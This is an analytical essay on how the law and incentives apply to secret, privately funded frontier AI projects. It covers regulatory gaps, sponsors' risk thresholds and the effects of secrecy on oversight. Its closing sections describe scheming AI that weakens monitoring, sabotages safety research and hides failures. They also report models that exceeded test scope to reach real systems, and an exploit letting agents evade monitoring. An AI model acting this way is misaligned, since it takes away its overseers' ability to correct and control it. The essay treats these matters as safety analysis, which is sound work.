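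Federal law could also override the state laws (pre-emption), but so far it hasn't. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration then tried other methods. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, but Congress has not yet passed a conflicting law.

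Pre-emption would affect the founder mainly by limiting what states could do next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state might then be unable to extend its rules to rich projects with no revenue, even though the federal law would not cover them either. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand.

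### What regulators would have to know first

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps common to the EU and American rules they studied: unclear scope, assessments tied to a single point in time, and regulators who can ask about a system only if they already know about it. They mostly have known laboratories in mind, and the gaps affect a hidden project differently.

For a known laboratory, the word "extensively" in the California and New York laws is the best example of unclear scope. Ten researchers trying a model for a week are probably not using it extensively, while a company whose unreleased model writes most of its code surely is. Between those cases, each company has to decide for itself when experimenting becomes extensive use. Each company also largely decides what its filings contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,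 2026) finds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internally used models a developer should disclose.

Fixed assessment times are a problem because a company can keep changing an internal model without launching a new version. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary.

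OpenAI announced its fluid proof eleven days after the model's training began, which shows how much can happen in a quarter. A developer that filed a summary the day before such a run started could wait almost three months to file the next, although SB 53 also calls for written updates "as appropriate". The EU Code handles this better because it ties reassessment to events such as a large increase in compute or access to new tools, though the company still decides whether a change is material.

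Neither of these problems matters much for the founder's project, which has no assessment to go out of date. The obstacle to enforcing the law is that regulators don't know the project exists. Normally a regulator establishes that a company is covered, demands information and then checks compliance. Here it would need the project's training compute and its affiliates' revenue to establish coverage, but it has no power to demand those facts until coverage is established. New York's register solves this problem only for large developers that obey the law, and even then it lists the companies but not the models they run internally.

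Other industries have solved versions of this problem. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site, and to drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing a new drug on people. The founder might therefore first deal with a regulator over the drug, years after the AI that designed it began work.

Secrecy accounts for only part of the legal gap. If the founder released the same model to the public and still had no revenue, California would require a transparency report covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not require a risk assessment, because that duty also applies only to large developers. The law therefore requires little of a small developer whether or not it releases its model. Release would make a bigger difference by letting users, researchers and journalists examine the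 model, and regulators could learn from what they found.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

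The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same date. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now represents it.

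For an unreleased model inside one of these six companies, the Accord goes further than the state laws in that its controls start during training, so nobody has to decide whether internal use is extensive. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, whereas the Accord commits each company to hire one. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers involves telling a regulator or the public what the auditors find. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes his description of the approach as "self-policing".

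The Accord doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it. These include Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, all the Chinese laboratories, and any private project. The founder's company might not even have a board with independent members. A voluntary agreement can bind only the companies invited to join, so this one was likely to cover the developers that the government and the public knew best. An earlier executive order, from June, set up voluntary government review of frontier models before public release, so it would never apply to a model that nobody intends to release.

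### Whether the thresholds are meant to exclude small projects

A defender of these laws could reply that the founder's exemption is deliberate. California's Legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also scaled its duties to the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A start-up with twenty staff can't spread compliance costs over billions in sales. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, made a similar point at a panel, where he said that conflicting state rules could burden smaller businesses especially heavily (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

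Lawmakers have limited attention, so they can reasonably start with the largest developers instead of imposing every duty on everyone. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP probably used about a fiftieth of the training compute of the newest frontier models. Exempting research also makes sense. New York's exemption covers academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, where many people usually know what a large project is doing. The EU's exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a private project can claim it more easily.

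But a revenue test treats two very different projects alike. A start-up that has raised $300 million and sold nothing yet is exempt, but it needs customers. When it finds them, it will have to publish a transparency report, outsiders will test its model, and if it does well, its revenue will eventually pass $500 million and end the exemption. The founder's exemption could last as long as the project does, because the project will never sell anything. Someone who can spend over $200 million on a single training run is also hard to describe as a small developer in need of relief.

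The compute test will also cover less over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year (a made-up rate), a system that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5.5 × 10²⁵ next year, and its developer would no longer be a frontier developer under any of the American laws or bills.

California's Legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds to account for more efficient training, but not lower them. An adjustment could therefore exempt more developers, but it could not extend the Act to cover the founder.

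SB 53 at least allows for its definitions to change in either direction. California's Department of Technology must review them every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The law's instructions to the department describe large frontier developers as "well-resourced", which fits the founder much better than a revenue figure does. But the department can only recommend a new definition, which the Legislature would have to pass.

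## Estimating how much danger a sponsor would accept for wealth or a longer life

If no law requires the founder with thirty engineers to assess a model's dangers before using it, a lot depends on how much danger the founder will accept. A decision-maker's acceptable-risk threshold is the highest chance of catastrophe at which they would still launch a system. Everyone who could launch a system has one, including the heads of known laboratories. A private sponsor makes the world more dangerous only if they have a higher threshold than whoever would otherwise have decided, or if fewer people can overrule them.

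### Profit and status

An AI system can be worth more to its owner if nobody else can use it. Suppose a system earns its owner $2 billion a year by spotting mispriced shares. If the owner sold access to a hundred trading firms, they would all buy the same shares, the prices would correct almost at once, and no firm would pay much for advice that all its rivals had. The same is true of a system that finds ore deposits or invents products before competitors do. Selling access makes more sense when customers don't compete over the results, as with help in writing letters.

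Exclusive use also changes who benefits. People who buy access to a system usually gain at least as much as they pay. When the owner instead keeps the system private and trades with it, much of the profit comes from other traders' losses, so the world gains far less than the owner's $2 billion.

The harm, meanwhile, can fall mostly on others. Suppose a system earns its owner *V* if it works and costs the owner *L* if it causes an accident, which has probability *p*. An owner who cares only about money launches if (1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*, which means

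*p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*).

If the gain is $10 billion and the owner's whole fortune is $5 billion, the owner's threshold is a 67% chance of an accident. If the accident would cost the world $1 trillion and the $10 billion were the only benefit, the threshold for someone who counted everybody's losses would be 1%. The thresholds differ so much because the owner can't lose more than $5 billion.

A company has this problem too, but a large one has more to lose. A laboratory worth $500 billion that risked all of it for the same $10 billion would have a threshold of 2%. Secrecy makes the problem worse if it lets the owner escape blame. If the chance of anyone tracing the accident to the owner were only 50%, the expected loss would halve and the threshold would rise from 67% to 80%.

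Status is a weaker reason for lasting secrecy, because people have to know about an achievement to admire it. But it can still motivate someone to hide a project until it succeeds, and to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons someone might want to speed up AGI.

These calculations work for accidents that the owner survives. If an accident could kill everyone, including the owner, a fortune is poor compensation for the risk, though a much longer life might be better.

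### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's paper asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, though it doesn't discuss secret projects. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

In his simplest version, the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching also has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

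(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would drop to 33%. The threshold also depends on how many years a person has left. A 65-year-old American man can expect about 18 more, so 20 extra years would justify a 53% risk by the same arithmetic.

Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only the founder gets it, the calculation is still correct for the founder, but the other eight billion people take the risk and get nothing, so the same method gives them a risk threshold of zero.

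The simple version also assumes that the choice is now or never. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 19%.

In the model, an early launch is better when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting does little to reduce it. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching is the better choice at any risk below about 69%.

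The old and the ill should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive the wait. Bostrom says the same of people who are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose. An 80-year-old billionaire therefore has reason to launch early because of age, but to wait because of wealth. However, if success would bring centuries of healthy life, the comfort of the next few years matters little by comparison.

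Even so, Bostrom favours a short pause once the system exists. Researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help with safety work. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. No pause is worthwhile if the risk starts at 1%.

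Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A selfish sponsor who followed it would build the system quickly and then spend months testing it, which is less reckless than one might expect from the 97% figure.

### Why longer life buys more risk than money

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), directly compares greater wealth with a longer life. In his baseline, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. Advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk, at the start, of killing everyone. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction at which using the AI would still be worthwhile for the population as a whole.

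The threshold depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. In Jones's middle case, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter, and the threshold is 4.9%. In a more cautious case, doubling cuts it to an eighth, and the threshold is 1.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise these thresholds only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because people who already have plenty gain little from more.

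If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the thresholds jump to 29.0% and 26.5%. Arithmetic explains most of the jump. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year. Adding the 1% death rate makes a lifetime worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years in present value. With a death rate of 0.5%, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67 years. Gambling 50 years to get 67 breaks even at a 25% risk. Jones describes the change in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* as a move from 4% to "25 percent or even more".

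This makes money a weak motive for risking extinction, especially for the rich. Jones points out that they should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for more consumption. Someone with $10 billion could hardly eat or travel better with $20 billion. But an extra century of life is worth about as much to a rich person as to anyone else. In this respect, a sponsor who wants a longer life is more worrying than one who wants another fortune.

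### A threshold for each age

A simpler model, which Bostrom's paper attributes to Binder (2021), makes it easier to compare decision-makers. Suppose someone cares only about being alive to enjoy a successful launch. They have a yearly chance *m* of dying while they wait, and the risk from the system, *p*, falls at a rate *s* a year as safety research continues.

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is the chance of dying in the meantime, *m*, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so it counts as *m*(1 − *p*). The benefit is the reduction in risk, *sp*. The person should therefore wait as long as *sp* is larger than *m*(1 − *p*), and launch when the two are equal. Solving for *p* gives the threshold

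*p*\* = *m* / (*m* + *s*).

Bostrom's more detailed model approaches the same formula, with a discount rate added to *m*, as life after a successful launch becomes much better than life before it.

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, *m* is the yearly chance that something other than AI kills everyone. If that is 0.1% and *s* is 10%, the threshold is 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or about 1%. If the person cares only about their own survival, *m* is their yearly chance of dying, which recent US life tables for men put at roughly 0.4% at age 45, 1.7% at 65 and 6% at 80.

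The table below uses these rounded figures. The third column shows how long each person would wait if the risk began at 50% and fell at 10% a year, allowing for their rising chance of dying as they age. The last column adds a 5% yearly chance of losing the project, which the next part explains.

| Decision-maker | Threshold now | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Threshold now with a 5% yearly chance of shutdown |
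|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about humanity's survival | 1% | 39 years, launching at 1% | Does not apply |
| Selfish, aged 45 | 4% | 15 years, launching at 11% | 35% |
| Selfish, aged 65 | 15% | 7 years, launching at 24% | 40% |
| Selfish, aged 80 | 38% | 2 years, launching at 41% | 52% |

The selfish 65-year-old would accept about fifteen times as much risk as the person who cares about humanity. Illness can raise the threshold further. Someone whose doctors expect them to live two more years has a yearly hazard of roughly 50% and a threshold of 83%. A rich sponsor in good health probably has a lower chance of dying than the average person of the same age. If the 65-year-old's yearly chance of dying were 1% instead of 1.7%, their threshold would be 9%.

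These numbers are illustrations, and *s* is close to a guess, because nobody knows how fast safety research reduces the chance of extinction or whether it does so at a steady rate. The 65-year-old's threshold would be about 5% if *s* were 30%, and about 46% if *s* were 2%. The ranking of the decision-makers is more reliable than any one figure, because a higher *m* raises the threshold for every value of *s*.

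In the formula so far, secrecy affects a sponsor's threshold only if it changes *s*. It might lower *s*, because a hidden project has few people to study its system and no outside testers. Its staff could still read published safety research, so progress would not be zero. If secrecy cut *s* from 10% to 5%, the 65-year-old's threshold would rise from 15% to 25%. Launching a more dangerous system would then be in the sponsor's selfish interest, because waiting would improve safety less.

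### Adding the chance of a shutdown

A sponsor can also lose the project without dying. A regulator might close it, an employee might expose it, or a new law might ban it. As an extension made here for illustration, let *d* be the yearly chance that this happens. If a closed project never restarts, losing it has the same effect in the formula as the sponsor's death, because either way the sponsor never gets the long life. The threshold becomes

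*p*\* = (*m* + *d*) / (*m* + *d* + *s*).

With *d* at 5% a year, the 45-year-old's threshold rises from 4% to 35%, while the 80-year-old's rises from 38% to 52%. Fear of a shutdown therefore raises the threshold most for younger sponsors and makes age much less important. The extension doesn't apply to the person who cares only about humanity, since humanity would survive the closure of one project.

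This effect would be largest for a project that breaks an explicit ban. The founder in the previous section might not be breaking any law, so *d* could be small for that project. A company that secretly trains a model above a treaty's compute limit has much more reason to fear inspectors, and so more reason to hurry. Known laboratories also have something like *d*, because they can lose a lawsuit, run out of money or find that a new law forbids their next model. But they don't usually expect to close just because somebody finds out that they exist.

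The formula assumes that nobody else would launch a similar system. If a more careful developer would soon succeed and sell the treatment, the sponsor would lose little by being shut down, and might do best to wait and buy it. If a less careful developer were about to launch, waiting would expose the sponsor to that developer's mistakes, so the sponsor would have a reason to go first. Both possibilities also apply to known laboratories, which often defend their speed by pointing to rivals.

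A higher *d* also deters people from starting. Suppose a project takes four years to build. Its chance of being finished is 82% if the yearly chance of shutdown is 5%, but only 37% if it is 25%. The highest risk the 65-year-old would accept rises from 40% to 73%. The total danger, which is the chance of finishing multiplied by the risk accepted, is therefore at most 33% in the first case and 27% in the second. In this example, better detection slightly reduces the total danger even though the remaining sponsors accept more risk, and it would reduce it further if some sponsors decided not to start. With different numbers, the total could rise.

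### Would a real sponsor think like this?

The calculations above value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, but few people behave that way. If someone discounts the future at 3% a year, their 40 remaining years are worth about 18 present years in Bostrom's model, and the 1,400 years are worth about 33. The break-even risk for a now-or-never launch then drops from 97% to 44%.

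People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Including a typical estimate of this aversion from health economics lowers the break-even risk again, from 44% to 35%. A cautious sponsor who discounts the future would therefore refuse many gambles that are worth taking under the simplest model, though 35% is still an extremely high chance of killing everyone. The break-even risk would be higher if life after success were more pleasant as well as longer.

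Caring about children changes the answer more. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on how the risk of extinction affects impatience, points out that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children. Extinction would kill the children too, so a parent who wants the family to continue has more to lose from a failed launch than from an ordinary death.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimated the size of this effect by rebuilding Bostrom's timing model and assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would do best to launch after eight months. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%, and would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Bostrom answers part of this objection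 by noting that younger people also care about their parents, who benefit from an early launch. But an old sponsor's closest relatives are mostly younger, so concern for family should make that sponsor more patient.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's paper, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach, saying it leaves out future generations and counts people's wellbeing while mostly ignoring what they want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but this is plausible, since most people have never shown much interest in living for centuries.

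Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A hidden project can't meet this standard, because it can't ask the public for permission without revealing itself. On this view, taking the risk in secret is wrong even if the sponsor has estimated it correctly. Known laboratories don't meet the standard either, but they could at least publish their estimates of the danger and let voters respond.

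Bostrom would probably accept some of this. His paper deliberately considers only people who already exist, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He told a reader that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. He says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a badly designed pause can backfire, for example by driving AI work underground.

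These objections weaken the case that anyone ought to launch early, but they are weaker evidence that a selfish sponsor wouldn't, because a sponsor can act on the calculation without having the right ethics. Häggström's point about what people want still matters for prediction. If very few rich people want to live for centuries so badly that they would risk everyone's death, very few will start such a project. The danger would then come from unusual individuals, and an average over the whole population would be little help in predicting what they do.

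Such a sponsor would also need a system that could both cure ageing and kill everyone, and the founder's 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP model is unlikely to be one. A small group inside a leading laboratory would face this choice sooner than the founder. For weaker systems, the calculations about money and accidents are more relevant than those about extinction.

### Known laboratories have mortal leaders too

The leaders of known AI laboratories also grow old, and several have said openly that their work could end in disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both companies have kept building more powerful systems.

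Amodei's range is well above the 1% threshold in the table, but the two aren't directly comparable because he was describing the prospects for AI as a whole, not the risk of launching one system. Someone who thinks others will build superintelligence anyway could also see a 20% overall risk as a reason to take part and try to lower it. Still, his statement shows that a person can believe the danger is large and carry on developing AI, even without secrecy or a plan to keep the benefits.

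AI leaders have also publicly invested in longevity research. NDTV's *Sam Altman's Anti-Ageing Bet* (2026) reports that Altman provided about $180 million of early funding for Retro Biosciences, a company developing treatments for ageing, and later backed a much larger funding round. OpenAI has built a specialised model to help the company redesign proteins. Jeff Bezos has invested in Altos Labs, which works in the same field.

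Retro's stated aim is to add about ten healthy years to people's lives, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The work is personal for its chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, who lost his father to Alzheimer's disease this year. Investments and aims like these are good evidence that people in the AI industry are interested in slowing ageing, but they aren't evidence that anyone would hide a project or accept a risk to others to live longer.

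The research is at an early stage. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an ophthalmologist in California injecting an experimental treatment into the eye of a man with glaucoma in April, as part of a trial. The treatment comes from research that tries to return old cells to a younger state. Retro's first drug is still in a safety trial, which the company recently expanded from 76 to 108 healthy volunteers, and there are no data yet on whether it helps patients. Even if an AI system designed a perfect drug tomorrow, the drug might still need years of trials before a sensible sponsor would take it.

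Ordinary medical progress could make sponsors accept less danger. If a treatment cut the 65-year-old's yearly chance of dying from 1.7% to 0.07%, the threshold without a shutdown risk would fall from 15% to below 1%, because the sponsor could wait decades for a safer superintelligence with little risk of dying first. Bostrom similarly finds that populations with much longer natural lives would want longer pauses, particularly if they don't discount the future heavily.

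Public and private developers both want to live longer, so that wish can't by itself make a hidden project more dangerous. Hidden projects differ partly in who chooses to sponsor them. Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People who secretly fund research to extend their own lives are probably even more unusual, because most people who are patient, cautious or worried about harming others will have decided against it.

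The other difference is how many people can refuse. If three selfish people aged 45, 65 and 80 must all agree to launch, they will wait until the risk falls to 4%, the most the 45-year-old would accept. If the 80-year-old decides alone, the threshold is 38%. Leaders of known laboratories normally need the cooperation of directors, investors and large numbers of staff, some of whom have publicly resigned over safety. These people can't always block a launch, however, and a controlling shareholder might override a board.

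The founder's thirty engineers could stop the project by all leaving. If the drug is only for the founder, they would be risking their lives for a salary, and should refuse even a small chance of extinction if they know about it. The founder would have to share the treatment, mislead them about the danger, or find a way to do without them, which gets easier as AI agents take over more of the engineering.

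## Judging how secrecy changes the chance of a serious mistake

A sponsor can cause a disaster by taking a bigger risk than they intended. Suppose a sponsor will accept a risk of up to 15%, and a system's true risk is 40%. If the staff estimate the risk at 10%, the sponsor will launch the system, wrongly believing that the risk is within the limit. Secrecy could make such errors more common even if the sponsor had no selfish motive, because fewer people could notice them.

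### Leaving the checking to a few dozen people

In an essay for AI Futures Project, which he runs, Daniel Kokotajlo argues against training AGI in secret. His argument starts from an expected gap of three to nine months between a capability's arrival and its announcement. Companies have kept some models internal for about that long before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues point out. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, according to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

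Kokotajlo expects that during the gap, only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams will know what the newest system can do. The leaders have reasons to prolong this secrecy, since they may fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown. That leaves a few dozen people to work out whether the system is aligned, about as many as the founder's entire staff.

An equally small group then decides which of their warnings to take seriously. In AI Futures Project's essay, this group is company executives and a few officials close to the US president. One of their decisions is whether to retrain the system so that people could probably read its thoughts. Retraining would take a lot of time and money and make the system weaker, nobody is sure it would work, and the system seems to be behaving well. People who have spent months on a project also want to believe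 that they haven't been reckless.

Kokotajlo then singles out alignment failures in which the system tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing the problem. Developers can learn from other failures by trial and error, as SpaceX does when a test rocket explodes. But once a system has wide access and is more capable than its developers, a single failure that it tries to conceal could be catastrophic. He expects hurried development to produce at least a few such failures, so he thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system whose owners believe it is aligned.

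The argument is strong on how few people would be checking but weaker on how much difference more people would make. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but a system that can fool thirty experts might also fool three thousand. The table uses made-up figures to show the chance that at least one reviewer notices a flaw, assuming that each reviewer's chance of seeing it is independent of the others'.

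| One reviewer's chance of noticing | With 30 reviewers | With 3,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 3% |

Secrecy matters most in the middle row, because a small team will probably find an obvious flaw without help, and a very well hidden one will probably escape everybody. Real reviewers aren't independent, since people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. This reduces the value of both 3,000 outsiders and thirty colleagues who have worked together for years.

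Someone also has to act on what the reviewers find. Suppose 10% of systems at some level of capability have a catastrophic flaw, and the developer's own staff catch and fix 70% of these flaws, leaving a 3% risk. If outsiders catch a third of the flaws that the staff missed and the developer fixes them all, the risk falls to 2%. If the developer ignores half of the outsiders' warnings, it falls only to 2.5%.

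### When the flawed system does the research

A mistake could be harder to correct if the system helps build its successor. Stix and colleagues, who work mainly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that companies have less reason to make an internal model safe and reliable, because no customer will see it fail. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request. A model that does AI research may also be allowed to run experiments on large amounts of compute and to edit the software that trains the next model.

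The company may then learn what its model can do from using it, sometimes after something has gone wrong, as happened with OpenAI's internal model for very long tasks.

Stix and colleagues' main fear is scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their hypothetical example, developers tell a system to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more resources and independence. It then gets more done by quietly working around obstacles such as long ethics reviews. Because training rewards results, it also strengthens the system's habit of avoiding oversight. Eventually the system might weaken the monitoring software, sabotage safety research or pass its goals on to its successors. By the time anyone noticed, copies of it could be running throughout the company.

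The developers might also have little time to notice a problem. Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI help cut it to a ninth, which is a third of a third, a normal year's progress would take six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling it would cut the compute needed to a twenty-seventh each year and fit a normal year's progress into four months.

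METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was already improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It believed that much of the increase came from AI itself, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR measured performance rather than algorithmic efficiency, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if a company's safety staff took six months to understand a new model in 2025, they might now have to do it in three to keep up.

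The evidence for scheming is weaker. Stix and colleagues cite examples from controlled tests and describe the scheming in them as incompetent. The feedback loop can also exist in projects that aren't secret, and Anthropic is now publicly known to have something like one. Secrecy adds to the danger because outside researchers and customers can't see an unexpected jump in ability. The founder probably has too little compute to run the loop quickly, but would have the same weak incentive to restrict a model that only insiders use.

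### When any one developer can act alone

The danger grows when several groups can each launch a system without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether to act. They show that the act will happen more often than it should, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, because one overly optimistic person is enough to cause it.

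Suppose that launching a system has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and launches if the estimate is above zero. A single developer will do so 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* developers will do so is

1 − 0.84^*n*,

which is 58% for five developers and 82% for ten. Each developer is as careful as before, and only their number has changed.

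The developers who go ahead will on average have estimated the value at about +0.5, so they will think they are doing good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

The developers can reduce this risk by pooling their estimates. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, and is above zero only 1.3% of the time. If the five take a majority vote, the chance of a launch is 3%. Each developer could also be more cautious. If each of the five launches only when their own estimate is above 0.83, the total chance of a launch falls back to 16%.

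Secrecy interferes with both remedies. A hidden developer can't ask rivals what they think of its system without revealing that the system exists. It can read their published views on AI risk, but these are about other systems. A developer also needs to know how many others could act in order to judge how cautious to be. Suppose there are five known developers and five hidden ones, and all ten require an estimate above 0.83 because they think there are only five. The chance that at least one launches is then 29%, nearly twice what they were aiming for.

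These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. If all the developers relied on the same research and made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many there were. The real chance is probably somewhere in between. Pooling also helps only with honest mistakes. A sponsor willing to accept a high risk for a longer life might go ahead even with an accurate estimate.

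Deferring to others has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends independent action, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. The same arithmetic shows one reason. If the true value is +1, a single developer launches 84% of the time, but five who must all agree launch only 42% of the time. A veto therefore blocks many good projects as well as bad ones. If the five averaged their estimates instead, they would launch a good system almost 99% of the time. Sharing information is therefore a better remedy than giving everyone a veto, but a hidden project can't use it without telling somebody.

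Known laboratories usually have no say in each other's launches, but outsiders can sometimes compare what happens inside them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the risk from misaligned agents inside their companies. METR could therefore examine four rivals' problems together, which none of the four could easily have done alone.

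### What scrutiny caught in 2026

Several failures at known laboratories in 2026 give some idea of which problems insiders find and which they miss. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts.

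That search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August, while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident that dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. It could have detected the fourth incident earlier but didn't until it was preparing to share records with an outside organization.

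The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a fifth case in its own testing. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this finding on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

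Outsiders also found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

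Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version as outside reviewers for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

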